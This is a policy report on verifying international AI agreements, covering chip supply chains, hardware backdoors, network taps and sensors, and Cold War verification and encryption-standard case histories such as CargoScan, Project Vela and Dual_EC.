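**Independent builds** avoid some of this work. Each side makes its own version of the tool from a common specification, and both versions read the same signal. The inspector can then rely on its own version for authentication, but the host still has to certify that version because it sits in the host's building. If the specification is faulty, both versions may give the same wrong result. A mismatch doesn't show who is at fault, because AI calculations can give slightly different results on different hardware.

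A single device can combine parts from both sides. Cankaya and colleagues do this to give their gateway random numbers that neither government can choose. Each side supplies its own number generator. Both generators commit to a string of bits before either reveals it, and the device then compares the strings bit by bit, recording 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. The result is random if even one side picked its bits at random, so each government has to trust only its own generator.

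Optical splitters, which have no electronics to tamper with, let each side watch the other's components, so the design offers both assurances for what happens inside the gateway. The host and inspector still need physical monitoring to establish that the building has no other connection to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built the device, and they want security specialists to attack it. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

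Buying parts from several suppliers is a weaker form of the same idea. If one supplier has planted a flaw, running the same calculation on another's hardware may expose it. Baker and colleagues note that this works against backdoors that the suppliers haven't coordinated. Using two suppliers influenced by the same government would add little protection against that government.

**Bug bounties**, or rewards for reporting flaws, can reveal problems of either kind. An unclaimed reward is only weak evidence that a tool is sound, because the best attackers may never have tried. According to Baker and colleagues, even companies with bug bounties rarely offer more than $100,000 for a critical hardware flaw. A flaw that let a country evade an AI agreement would be worth far more to its government, whose own specialists might not be allowed to claim the reward.

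### Chips that one bloc controls

All these methods work best on small devices built for one purpose and worst on AI chips. An AI chip's design is a commercial secret, its circuits are very complex, and only a few companies can make it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a narrow supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need comes from three firms: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

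Koopmanschap and Barten see this concentration as an advantage, because inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. But all these companies are in the United States or in places with close security ties to it, which gives China a reason to distrust any verification feature built into their chips. If China hosted these chips, it would worry that the feature leaks data or lets Washington disable them. The United States would have the opposite problem when inspecting a Chinese data centre full of Huawei-designed chips. American inspectors could not safely accept a signed compliance report from a chip whose designer answers to the Chinese government.

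Baker and colleagues write that a government would need to confirm that an untrusted designer's manufactured chip matches the claimed design and that the design has no backdoors. It would also need to know who controls the cryptographic keys. Designers usually keep the authority to approve new firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, so a chip that passed every test on arrival could behave differently after an update. One remedy is to cancel the designer's key and give the authority to someone else.

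The security record of existing chips is discouraging. Individual researchers with small budgets have broken the security features in leading companies' chips several times. Intel counted 55 flaws discovered in 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's hardware-level technologies for protecting data and software. Engineers can fix some flaws with an update, but usually can't repair the circuits after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

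*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the available defences from design to manufacture and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. It recommends several layers of checks, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral third-party authorities to help overcome the industry's secrecy.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a mechanism to AI chips that would serve as the trusted third party, because it is so hard to find or create an institution that all the major powers trust. But someone has to check that mechanism before either government will treat it as neutral, so the proposal reduces the need for a trusted institution without removing it. Rivals might still find it easier to agree on a body that examines chips than on one that inspects their data centres.

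### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues identify six sets of methods that could each, if fully developed, check compliance without the others. They drew on published research and interviews with 18 experts in fields such as computer security, hardware and international relations. These sets differ greatly in how much they depend on whoever made the AI chips.

| Layer | Trust needed in the AI chip's maker | What it depends on instead |
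|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Very high | Costly checks of designs, factories and keys |
| Network taps | Low for taps between servers; higher for taps close to the chip | A tap that both sides accept, and secure computers to analyse the data |
| Analogue sensors, such as power meters | Low, if the inspector can check the chip's stated performance | Sound sensors, and secure computers to re-run some of the work |
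| Whistleblower programmes | None | Insiders who know of a violation and will report it |
| Staff interviews | None | Insiders who can't lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | None | An agency's reach, and whether other governments believe it |

The layers that rely on people avoid the manufacturing problem altogether. They work better when a violation needs many participants. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 85 core contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 712, though the companies define the term differently. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will know enough to report a violation. Whistleblower programmes and interviews work much better when the host cooperates, for example by letting inspectors meet its staff regularly.

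Among the technical layers, taps and sensors have the advantage that the inspector doesn't have to rely on the AI chip's own reports. Engineers can add them to existing data centres and buy their parts from suppliers chosen for security. To analyse the data, Baker and colleagues suggest a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that the two sides secure together. The inspector supplies and operates the machines so that it can trust the results, while the host controls everything that leaves the room so that it can limit what the inspector learns. Harack and colleagues' scheme is similarly divided between simple verification hardware in ordinary data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have checked.

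Even a trusted cluster depends on the company that makes its chips. To repeat the host's calculations exactly, the inspector may need the same kind of chip, with any flaws it contains. The host could instead convert its code to run on the inspector's chips, but the check would then be approximate. The inspector could also imitate the host's chip in software, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this takes roughly 10,000 times as much computing, so it would work only for tiny samples. A country with no advanced chip industry might have no supplier it fully trusts, even for its own cluster. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

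Taps and sensors also give less detail than a chip could. A power meter can help estimate how much computing took place, but a small undeclared job could fall within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore must choose between detailed evidence that depends heavily on the chipmaker and rougher evidence that doesn't. Rough evidence may be enough for a rule about very large training runs, but it becomes less useful as better algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips.

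Physical access can make up for some of this. Scher and Thiergart argue that it can often replace technical tools that don't exist yet. Inspectors could count chips, install cameras and check that nothing leaves the building. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as usable today, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an arrangement in which operators switch off any hardware that inspectors can't verify, and inspectors then confirm that it stays off. This works whoever made the chip, because a chip without power can't train a model. But the host loses the use of the chip, so governments would probably accept this only as a last resort.

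Most of the designs compared here are untested against a determined state. Baker and colleagues outline a plausible answer to every problem they found, but they expect that states could still evade all three technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

### Openness without shared control

For a device as simple as a power meter, it hardly matters which government runs the research, as long as foreign engineers can read the designs, take units apart and build their own versions. A foreign laboratory could test the meter against its own instruments and would hardly need a seat on the committee that paid for it. One country could then fund all the research and move quickly. The Institute for Progress' *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends something close to this, an open research initiative with public backing.

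Milton argues that more complex tools also need testing by a state's cyber specialists. Baker and colleagues would have intelligence agencies or an international contest test the tools after early trials and before mass production. They doubt that complete openness is wise, since it could help a host get around a tool before its designers have had time to fix its weaknesses. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential. Under national control, one government would decide alone which details to publish, which would invite its rival's suspicion.

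A rival could still run its own secret tests on the published parts, so openness preserves more of the benefit than this objection suggests. But if the rival finds a flaw, it must choose between reporting it, which reveals something about its skill at attack, and staying silent, perhaps to exploit the flaw later. Under a reciprocal agreement it has some reason to report, because the other side may find and use the same flaw. It has less reason if the programme's owner can ignore the report. Shared oversight could settle in advance who must repair a flaw, how quickly, and whether a host may disconnect the tool in the meantime.

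Control of the research also affects which rules anyone can check, though this matters less for general-purpose tools. Baker and colleagues point out that much of the work is the same for many rules, because the inspector first has to establish which models, data and code the host used. Their examples of such rules include safety tests, limits on military models and a promise to share access to a country's best models. With a trusted cluster and a reliable record of the host's computing, governments could change the tests without replacing the equipment.

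Other tools suit only one kind of rule. Scher and Thiergart describe a limit on the data that can pass in and out of a small group of chips, perhaps 128 of them. The limit leaves enough capacity to send text answers to users but too little for the chips to take part efficiently in a large training run spread over many groups. That would be useful for a rule against large training runs, but it would not help a developing country check whether it was getting the advanced model that the leading government had promised, even if that government published the design openly.

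Even a general-purpose tool reflects choices about scale. Baker and colleagues concentrate on activities that use thousands of advanced chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. A government worried about smaller military systems might choose differently. Someone also has to decide whether a measurable limit, such as an amount of computing, is a good measure of the danger. Baker and colleagues would include affected groups, technical experts and officials in that decision.

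Publication also leaves the builder in charge of production and updates, and it doesn't always end suspicion of the author, as some American encryption standards have shown. A host that must install the device therefore needs the right to test it and a say over update keys and repairs. A government that wants to check compliance with a rule the leader doesn't care about needs influence over the budget, or money to build the tool itself.

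## Case histories: research and tools run by one government

Since the 1950s, governments have had to decide whether to trust verification tools and data that another government controlled. In most of the best-known cases, the United States controlled them. Encryption standards belong with these cases even though they are not verification tools, because foreign governments had to decide whether to rely on mathematics that a US agency had designed or chosen.

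### Seismic data from Nevada

In 1958 President Eisenhower would not negotiate a ban on nuclear tests until scientists had agreed how to monitor one. Experts from four Western and four Eastern countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August, and the Western scientists formed a single team, according to Scoville in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. This Conference of Experts concluded that a "workable and effective control system" was technically feasible. The system would have needed 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships.

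Both sides shaped the design, but the evidence on underground explosions, the hardest kind to detect, came from one American test. Barth recounts in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) that the experts had to extrapolate from seismic records of Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton explosion in September 1957. In October 1958 the United States finished Hardtack II, a series of 37 tests, seven of them underground. The following January, American negotiators told the Soviets that small underground explosions were considerably harder to detect and identify than the experts had thought. According to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, James Fisk, who had chaired the American team in Geneva, considered the Hardtack II data much more reliable than Rainier's.

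Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data. When Soviet seismologists met the Americans to discuss it in November 1959, the two delegations disagreed about almost everything. The Soviets said the American seismograph, the Benioff, distorted signals and did not match the 1958 specification. They also wanted to exclude readings from two Californian stations and from every station between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres from the explosion. They could reanalyse the American records but could not repeat the experiment, because the Soviet Union did not carry out its first underground test until 1961.

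The Americans and Soviets fitted different formulas to the same five explosions. For an explosion of *Y* kilotons, the American formula gave a seismic magnitude of 3.65 + log *Y* and the Soviet formula gave 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The results differ by only about 0.1 at 20 kilotons but by 0.55 at 1 kiloton. The larger difference matters a great deal because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones. By the American formula, inspectors looking for a 1-kiloton explosion would have to distinguish it from 25,000 earthquakes a year, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000.

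Each side accused the other of bad faith. Soviet officials complained of "tendentious use of one-sidedly developed material". Their chief scientist, Yevgeny Fedorov, asked why the American team included Albert Latter, a declared opponent of a test ban. Latter had helped develop a theory that a country could weaken an explosion's seismic signal by a factor of up to 300 by setting off the bomb in a huge cavern. The Soviets replied that a cavern would make no difference or might even strengthen the signal. Hans Bethe, an American physicist who wanted a ban, also defended Latter's theory. Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality. However, he found no evidence in the official records that the Soviets disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to stress disagreement.

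The talks ended without agreement. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal. The quarrel over data was one reason, but the Pentagon and the US Atomic Energy Commission had also opposed a ban from the start. In 1963 the governments still disagreed about on-site inspections, with Moscow offering three a year and Washington asking for seven.

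Later experience suggests the Americans were too pessimistic. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as negotiators had wished in 1963, and the network designed in 1958 would have done better than its designers expected. Relying on one country's test site was also a mistake, because the hot rock beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves. An explosion there looks smaller from a distance than an equal one at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan. American tests alone could hardly have shown this difference, and the two governments did not measure explosions together at both sites until 1988.

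### Project Vela

The dispute made the US government willing to pay for seismology. In the early 1960s the Pentagon increased its funding for seismology research more than thirtyfold, according to Barth. Much of the money went through Project Vela, which the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency had begun in 1959 to improve detection of nuclear tests underground, in the atmosphere and in space. That one agency set the project's aims and chose its contractors.

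Vela also paid for the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network. Between 1961 and 1967 the United States installed identical instruments at about 120 stations in some 60 countries. Local institutions ran the stations and lent their recordings to an American data centre, which copied them onto microfilm and sold the copies cheaply to anyone who asked. Each recording included calibration marks so that users could check the instrument's performance. The network's short-period seismograph was the Benioff, the model the Soviet delegation had attacked in 1959.

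Dozens of governments accepted American seismographs on their soil, though they gave up little by doing so. A seismograph in a university basement records earthquakes and distant explosions, and the host got free equipment and access to everyone else's data. The Soviet Union and China stayed out. The US Air Force also ran a separate, classified network, so US monitoring was only partly open.

The seismograph network helped change what scientists believed, although no treaty depended on it. Seismologists used its records to establish the theory of plate tectonics, and many researchers with no role in weapons policy learned to tell earthquakes from explosions. Vela also tested the cavern theory. In 1966 the United States set off a small nuclear device under Mississippi, in a cavity made by an earlier explosion, and the signal was roughly 70 times weaker than normal. The test showed that concealment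 was possible, as the Americans had said in 1959, but that it weakened the signal less than the figure they had used.

Vela is probably the best example of what a single government can do quickly. It built a global network in about six years, and no international committee had to approve the budget. But its openness mostly benefited countries that had little reason to object, and the comprehensive test ban it was meant to make possible did not open for signature until 1996.

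### An X-ray machine at a Soviet missile plant

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles, including the Soviet SS-20. A plant at Votkinsk, Russia, had assembled SS-20s and was still assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. American inspectors at the plant's gate had to make sure a closed canister on a railcar did not hold the banned missile. To check, the United States built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough to scan a railcar as it rolled past. The Soviet Union had no part in developing it. The Center for Humane Technology published a correction after a guest on its podcast described CargoScan as a joint US–Soviet development.

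Soviet officials had several chances to examine the scanner. In April 1988, before the INF Treaty entered into force, a Soviet delegation inspected a full-scale model in New Mexico, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*. Soviet engineers later laid the foundation for the scanner's building at Votkinsk and put up a shielding wall. In December 1989 the two governments signed a *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which set out the host's rights in detail.

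| Risk to the host | What Soviet staff could do |
|---|---|
| The equipment has a hidden second use | Examine it on arrival, read the manuals before the Americans used them, watch installation and testing, and have it removed if it could do anything unrelated to the treaty |
| The X-ray beam is stronger than declared | Measure it with their own instruments; the Americans could not switch it on without telling them first |
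| The image shows too much of the missile | Put a shield and radiation detectors on the railcar, and watch the inspectors erase any image that covered too large an area |
| The inspectors alter the record | Countersign both paper copies of every image |

The machine had to measure only the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The agreed image therefore covered strips along the top and bottom of that stage and left out a band 139 centimetres wide down the middle. Soviet staff could block the beam from reaching the middle of the missile, so they didn't have to trust American software to hide that part.

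The memorandum set stricter rules for the hand-held neutron detectors used in inspections elsewhere. The inspecting side had to bring three devices, and the host chose one to buy. The host then had 30 days to study that device before deciding whether to allow the type. It could also partly dismantle the other two with the inspectors present.

The Federation of American Scientists reports that the treaty gave both sides the right to use an imaging machine, but the Soviets chose not to install one at the American plant they monitored in Utah. To install one later, they would first have had to explain which design features prevented the machine from imaging forbidden parts of a missile. The United States, as host, wanted much the same assurances as the Soviet Union did.

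These rights did not prevent a crisis. In February 1990, after the scanner had been installed and tested, Soviet officials raised objections about its storage of data on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. On 1 March they refused to let a missile railcar go through the scanner. The railcar waited under American observation until 9 March, when the Soviets sent it and two others off without a scan. The US secretary of state protested to his Soviet counterpart. According to the Federation of American Scientists, experts from both capitals then spent five days at the plant and agreed on changes that met the Soviet objections without reducing the scanning allowed by the treaty. The scanner was working by the end of March. Lifflander (2015) calls the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

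CargoScan therefore entered service 22 months after the treaty did, and almost 16 months after the deadline for allowing each side to set up permanent monitoring. In the meantime, inspectors could open canisters and measure them by hand, so the plant was still monitored. Monitoring at Votkinsk under the treaty continued until 2001, as planned. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019 over a Russian cruise missile, a dispute unrelated to the scanner.

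### UNSCOM and the intelligence services

The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) had few staff or instruments of its own, although it looked more international than CargoScan. The Security Council created it in 1991 to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent it inspectors, and the United States flew a U-2 spy plane for it. From 1996 its inspectors also recorded the radio traffic of Iraqi security units they suspected of moving forbidden material, and relied on national intelligence agencies to help interpret the recordings.

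This help was valuable because Iraq was concealing evidence and UNSCOM could not have built an eavesdropping service itself. It also gave the agencies a chance to gather intelligence for their own purposes. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had hidden antennas in equipment for UNSCOM's remote cameras. The antennas picked up Iraqi military communications that had nothing to do with banned weapons, and the commission's leaders reportedly did not know about them. American officials said that US support for UNSCOM was meant to overcome Iraq's concealment, not to bring down its government.

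Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and now there was evidence to support the accusation. Russia and China were already hostile to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and the reports made it very hard to defend the commission as neutral. Butler had already withdrawn the inspectors in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, but the reports helped ensure that UNSCOM never went back. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. Iraq did not let inspectors return until November 2002, almost four years after they had left.

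The INF memorandum would have allowed the Soviet Union to have a device like the hidden antennas removed from its territory. Iraq, which had accepted inspections after losing a war, had no comparable power to refuse equipment, and UNSCOM's formal ownership of the equipment did not protect Iraq either. An international body that depends on one government for its instruments may be under national control in practice, and other governments will treat it that way once they find out.

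### Three encryption standards

A cipher is a method of scrambling data so that only someone with the key can read it. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited cryptographers anywhere in the world to propose one for the new Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. NIST wrote the requirements and kept the final decision. It published the 15 accepted candidates and required the designers to explain their choices and discuss known attacks. For two years cryptographers attacked one another's designs and compared results at public conferences. In October 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen.

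Governments and companies around the world adopted AES, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included it in its standards. In 2003, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, approved it for classified US government data. A competition run entirely by one country produced a tool that its rivals were willing to use. The winner's foreign origin helped, but most of the finalists were at least partly American, and cryptographers had examined those just as closely.

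The NSA designed Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator for encryption, which needs numbers that an attacker can't predict. ISO adopted it in November 2005, before NIST did. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, quote the NSA's description of the standardization effort as "a challenge in finesse". The design was public but still had room for a hidden weakness.

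The standard fixes two points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but finding the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step the generator has a secret number *s*. It outputs most of the digits of one coordinate of *sQ*, and one coordinate of *sP* becomes the next secret number. Now suppose someone knows a number *e* for which *P* = *eQ*. That person can recover *sQ* from the output and multiply it by *e*:

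*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*.

This gives the next secret number and all later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but this leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Whoever chose the two points could easily have chosen them in a way that let them know *e*. Nobody else could calculate *e* or prove that the NSA didn't have it.

Public review found the possible back door within two years, when cryptographers pointed it out in 2007. The standards bodies did not act on it for about six more years, until after documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described efforts to weaken commercial encryption. ISO and other bodies then withdrew their support for the generator. Menn (2017), in *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight*, also reports that the US government had paid the security company RSA $10 million to include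 the generator in a widely used software kit.

The NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, in 2013, and the United States proposed them to ISO the next year for small devices with little computing power. NSA employees edited the draft standard. Experts from several countries asked for a design rationale explaining why the designers had made each choice and which attacks they had tried. In 2015 the NSA's representative told them that this was not the designers' job. Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate, told Menn, "I don't trust the designers." All seven German experts were "very concerned". Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but he too said that trust in US government participants had disappeared after Dual_EC.

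The NSA finally supplied a rationale in 2017, which made matters worse. It claimed that every version had a safety margin of more than 25%, the share of the cipher's rounds of scrambling that the best known attacks failed to reach. When ISO experts calculated the margins from the document's figures, they got results as low as 12.5% for Simon and no higher than 18.2% for Speck. The designers replied that the experts had mistaken a very cautious estimate for an exact one. At a meeting that October, the NSA's editors refused to say whether the agency knew of attacks that outsiders had not discovered.

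National delegations voted on drafts three times, with results of 15 to 8, 15 to 7 and 14 to 8 in favour. Only the second vote passed the two-thirds mark. The committee cancelled the project in April 2018. It said that it was not judging the ciphers' security and that the designers had refused requests for information. The NSA's *SIMON and SPECK Information Paper* later answered part of the question that the agency's editors had declined to answer. It stated that the agency knew of no technique that would let anyone exploit the ciphers, and cited more than 70 outside analyses.

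The rejection applied to only one standard. In November 2018 ISO published standards for using both ciphers in radio tags, according to the NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*. ISO (2025) assigns the Simon standard to its committee on automatic identification, whose members specialise in tags and barcodes. Cryptographers had rejected the NSA's ciphers before these specialists approved them, so the choice of reviewers may have mattered as much as the ciphers.

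### National ownership or secrecy

American control alone can't explain why some of these tools failed, since the United States also ran the AES competition, paid for the seismograph network and built CargoScan. NIST issued both AES and Dual_EC. Tomer Ashur, who represented Belgium at ISO and, with Luykx, wrote about the dispute, emphasized explanation. "If you can't motivate your decisions, we can't trust you," he said of the NSA, in remarks quoted by East Carolina University. He added that the Russians and Chinese had been much more cooperative in addressing concerns about their own proposals. If he is right, a country can find it easier to accept a tool from a rival that answers questions than from an ally that doesn't.

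Secrecy is a better explanation, but only if it means more than keeping a design unpublished. The designs of Dual_EC, Simon and Speck were all public, and American negotiators had shared the Hardtack II data. In each case outsiders lacked something that publication did not provide: the origin of two points on a curve, the designers' own attempts to break their ciphers, or results from an explosion in different rock. CargoScan's hosts, by contrast, could check what worried them by measuring the beam themselves and seeing which parts of the missile it reached. The host of an AI network tap would similarly need to know who chose its cryptographic constants.

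A builder's record also affects how much a test can reassure others. In the earlier worked example, a review that would catch two in three planted flaws found none, which cut the suspicion of rigging from 30% to 12.5%. If a previous scandal had raised the initial suspicion to 60%, the same clean review would leave it at 33%, above the 30% the first builder started with. Simon and Speck's designers probably faced something like this after Dual_EC. If a government exploits one verification tool, others may find it harder to accept its next one, even if that tool is sound.

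Ownership still matters, because the owner decides what to keep secret. ISO's experts could vote against the NSA but could not make it answer their questions, and the Soviet seismologists could not order a test in different rock. Shared oversight might have given the experts their answers and the seismologists their test, but it would not necessarily have produced agreement. In 1959 the Soviet government wanted a quick ban and many American officials didn't want one at all, so more data might have given the two delegations more to argue about. CargoScan had an advantage because both governments had already signed the treaty and wanted it to work.

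These cases are a small, non-random sample. They are well known partly because they went conspicuously well or badly, and many involve the same country, so they are weak evidence of how governments would react to a Chinese tool. They also differ from AI verification. A company that distrusts one cipher can use another, but a host that rejects the only approved network tap may have to give up the agreement. CargoScan needed just two measurements of one part of a missile, while an AI tool may have to handle far more sensitive data. One government controlled the main tool or evidence in every case, so the cases can show which kinds of national control other governments accepted, but not how much better or worse a joint programme would have done.

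## Case histories: research shared between governments

Rival governments have sometimes done verification research together or tested each other's tools. The United States produced the first serious plan for such research in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

### Inspectors who do research

In January 1946 the US State Department appointed five consultants to study how the world could control atomic energy. One was Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. David Lilienthal chaired the group and Dean Acheson led the committee that supervised it, so their work became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. After seven weeks, the consultants concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone could not enforce a ban on atomic weapons.

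They argued that inspectors can't search intelligently for a kind of factory they have never heard of, and that a plant's operator might discover a way to evade them first. The control agency therefore had to do its own research and know at least as much as anyone who might try to deceive it. They also worried about recruiting inspectors. One uranium enrichment plant might need 300, and good scientists were unlikely to want a job that was mostly policing and auditing.

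*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every dangerous plant and do research on atomic explosives. Nations and companies could do safer work under licence. In the chapter reprinted by Atomic Archive, the Authority sends its scientists to licensed laboratories "in the dual role of research workers and inspectors". The scheme would also make violations easier to recognise. Only the Authority could legally mine uranium, so any national mine would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

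This goes further than joint work on instruments, since the inspectors would also do research on the technology they inspect. In AI, that would mean an international laboratory that trains advanced models. Training models could help inspectors keep up with new methods. The power-meter detector described earlier relies on the regular cycle of today's large training runs, and inspectors who had never trained such a model might not hear of a new method that lacked the cycle. But the laboratory would also teach its members how to build advanced AI. Sharing nuclear information carried a similar risk. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed just to discuss the plan at the United Nations could shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year.

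Bernard Baruch, President Truman's choice as American delegate, presented a modified plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He said the Authority was to be "the world's leader in the field of atomic knowledge and development" (Atomic Archive, *The Baruch Plan*, 1946). He also insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working. The consultants had left that timing to the US government. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, starting with a ban on atomic weapons and the destruction of existing ones.

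In December the Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. Baruch's timetable required the Soviet Union to open its mines and plants while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the United States to give up its bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

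A different timetable might not have saved the plan. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal, after a scientific adviser warned that Moscow seemed to oppose all verification. Forty years later Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) calls the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. The episode shows that governments that agree on who does the research would still have to settle who gives something up first. It provides no evidence on whether doing research makes inspectors better at their job, because the Authority never existed.

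### Twenty years of seismology in Geneva

The Group of Scientific Experts was much less ambitious, and it lasted. In March 1976 Sweden submitted papers on international monitoring of a nuclear test ban to the disarmament conference in Geneva. On 22 July the conference set up the Group, as Console recounts in *The GSE Story*. Its task was to work out how countries could cooperate to detect and identify seismic events. It did not negotiate the ban.

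The Group's members came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. A Swede, Ola Dahlman, chaired it for much of its life, and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years, according to NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute he directed. The Group had time to test its ideas, whereas the 1958 Conference of Experts had finished its design in less than eight weeks, with data from one American underground explosion.

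The Group of Scientific Experts ran three large technical tests of seismic data exchange. In 1984 national stations exchanged short lists of measurements, such as when a seismic wave arrived and how strong it was. In 1991 they also exchanged full recordings, which experimental data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington analysed. The last test, GSETT-3, began in 1995 and was meant to be a realistic trial of a global system, with data flowing quickly to a single international centre near Washington.

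Control of GSETT-3 was divided. The United States hosted the data centre, but an international staff worked there and the Group supervised the whole test from Geneva. Ringdal (1996) judged that the staff had worked together efficiently and that international participation had been crucial to both development and daily operation. He also reported that recruiting enough countries had been harder and much slower than expected. Many new participants needed money, equipment or training from another government. Organisers who want wide membership for legitimacy may have to pay for some countries to take part.

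Serious negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began in January 1994. Under the negotiating mandate, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, diplomats were to take the Group's work into account. The negotiations finished in 1996, and that August the Group reported on what GSETT-3 meant for the seismic part of the treaty's monitoring system. The treaty opened for signature in September. It is still not in force, because nine of the states that must ratify it haven't done so. The monitoring network operates anyway and has detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

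The Group's research did not need all of its twenty years. Talks on a full ban had broken down after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and for more than a decade there was no treaty for the Group's system to serve. With no deadline, the Group could wait for unanimity. The Conference on Disarmament (1984) received the Group's third report with a note from Dahlman that the members had adopted it unanimously. This was during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War, a few months after the talks on intermediate-range missiles had collapsed.

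### Measuring the same explosions

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 grew out of a dispute over whether the Soviet Union was complying with limits on nuclear tests. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. A companion treaty of 1976 covered explosions for purposes such as excavation. Both governments said they were observing the limits, but the US Senate had approved neither treaty, and throughout the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

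The accusation depended on seismographs outside the Soviet Union. American analysts converted magnitudes into yields with a formula based mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock weakens seismic waves. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) recount in *The Politics of Verification* that a US Air Force scientific panel accepted in 1977 that the formula needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. Soviet tests close to the limit could therefore look like violations.

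The readings also had random error, which officials gave as a "factor of two", meaning that 95% of readings for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. They told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. This was unlikely, because a 300-kiloton explosion had only a 1 in 40 chance of being measured at 150 or less, and the chance that two such explosions would both be measured that low was 1 in 1,600, as Lamb (1988) calculated in *Monitoring Yields of Underground Nuclear Tests Using Hydrodynamic Methods*.

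Combining several kinds of seismic wave would have reduced the error. If *n* independent methods each have an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is

*K*^(1/√*n*).

Combining two methods of estimating an explosion's yield, each uncertain by a factor of 2, reduces the uncertainty to a factor of 1.6, and combining three reduces it to 1.5. But seismologists needed access to Soviet territory more than better seismographs, because some of the waves used by the additional methods were hard to record from abroad, and correcting the bias from calibrating with Nevada tests required explosions of known yield at the Soviet site.

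American scientists got some of that access before their government did. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, proposed that it and the Soviet Academy of Sciences run seismic stations near each other's national test sites. The two sides signed an agreement within a week. *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (Cochran, 1987) reports that NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks and that the first station in Kazakhstan was running on 9 July. By the end of August there were three, each about 200 kilometres from the test site.

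Both governments limited what the scientists could do. When Soviet testing resumed in February 1987, Soviet officers shut down and sealed the stations around the time of each explosion, and in the first months the stations were off about half the time. Cochran thought this did little harm, because the project was meant to show that scientists could detect secret tests, not measure announced ones. The Reagan administration barred Soviet seismologists from visiting the proposed Nevada stations unless they first watched a demonstration of its preferred measuring method, CORRTEX. If they declined, they could stay in the country for only seven days.

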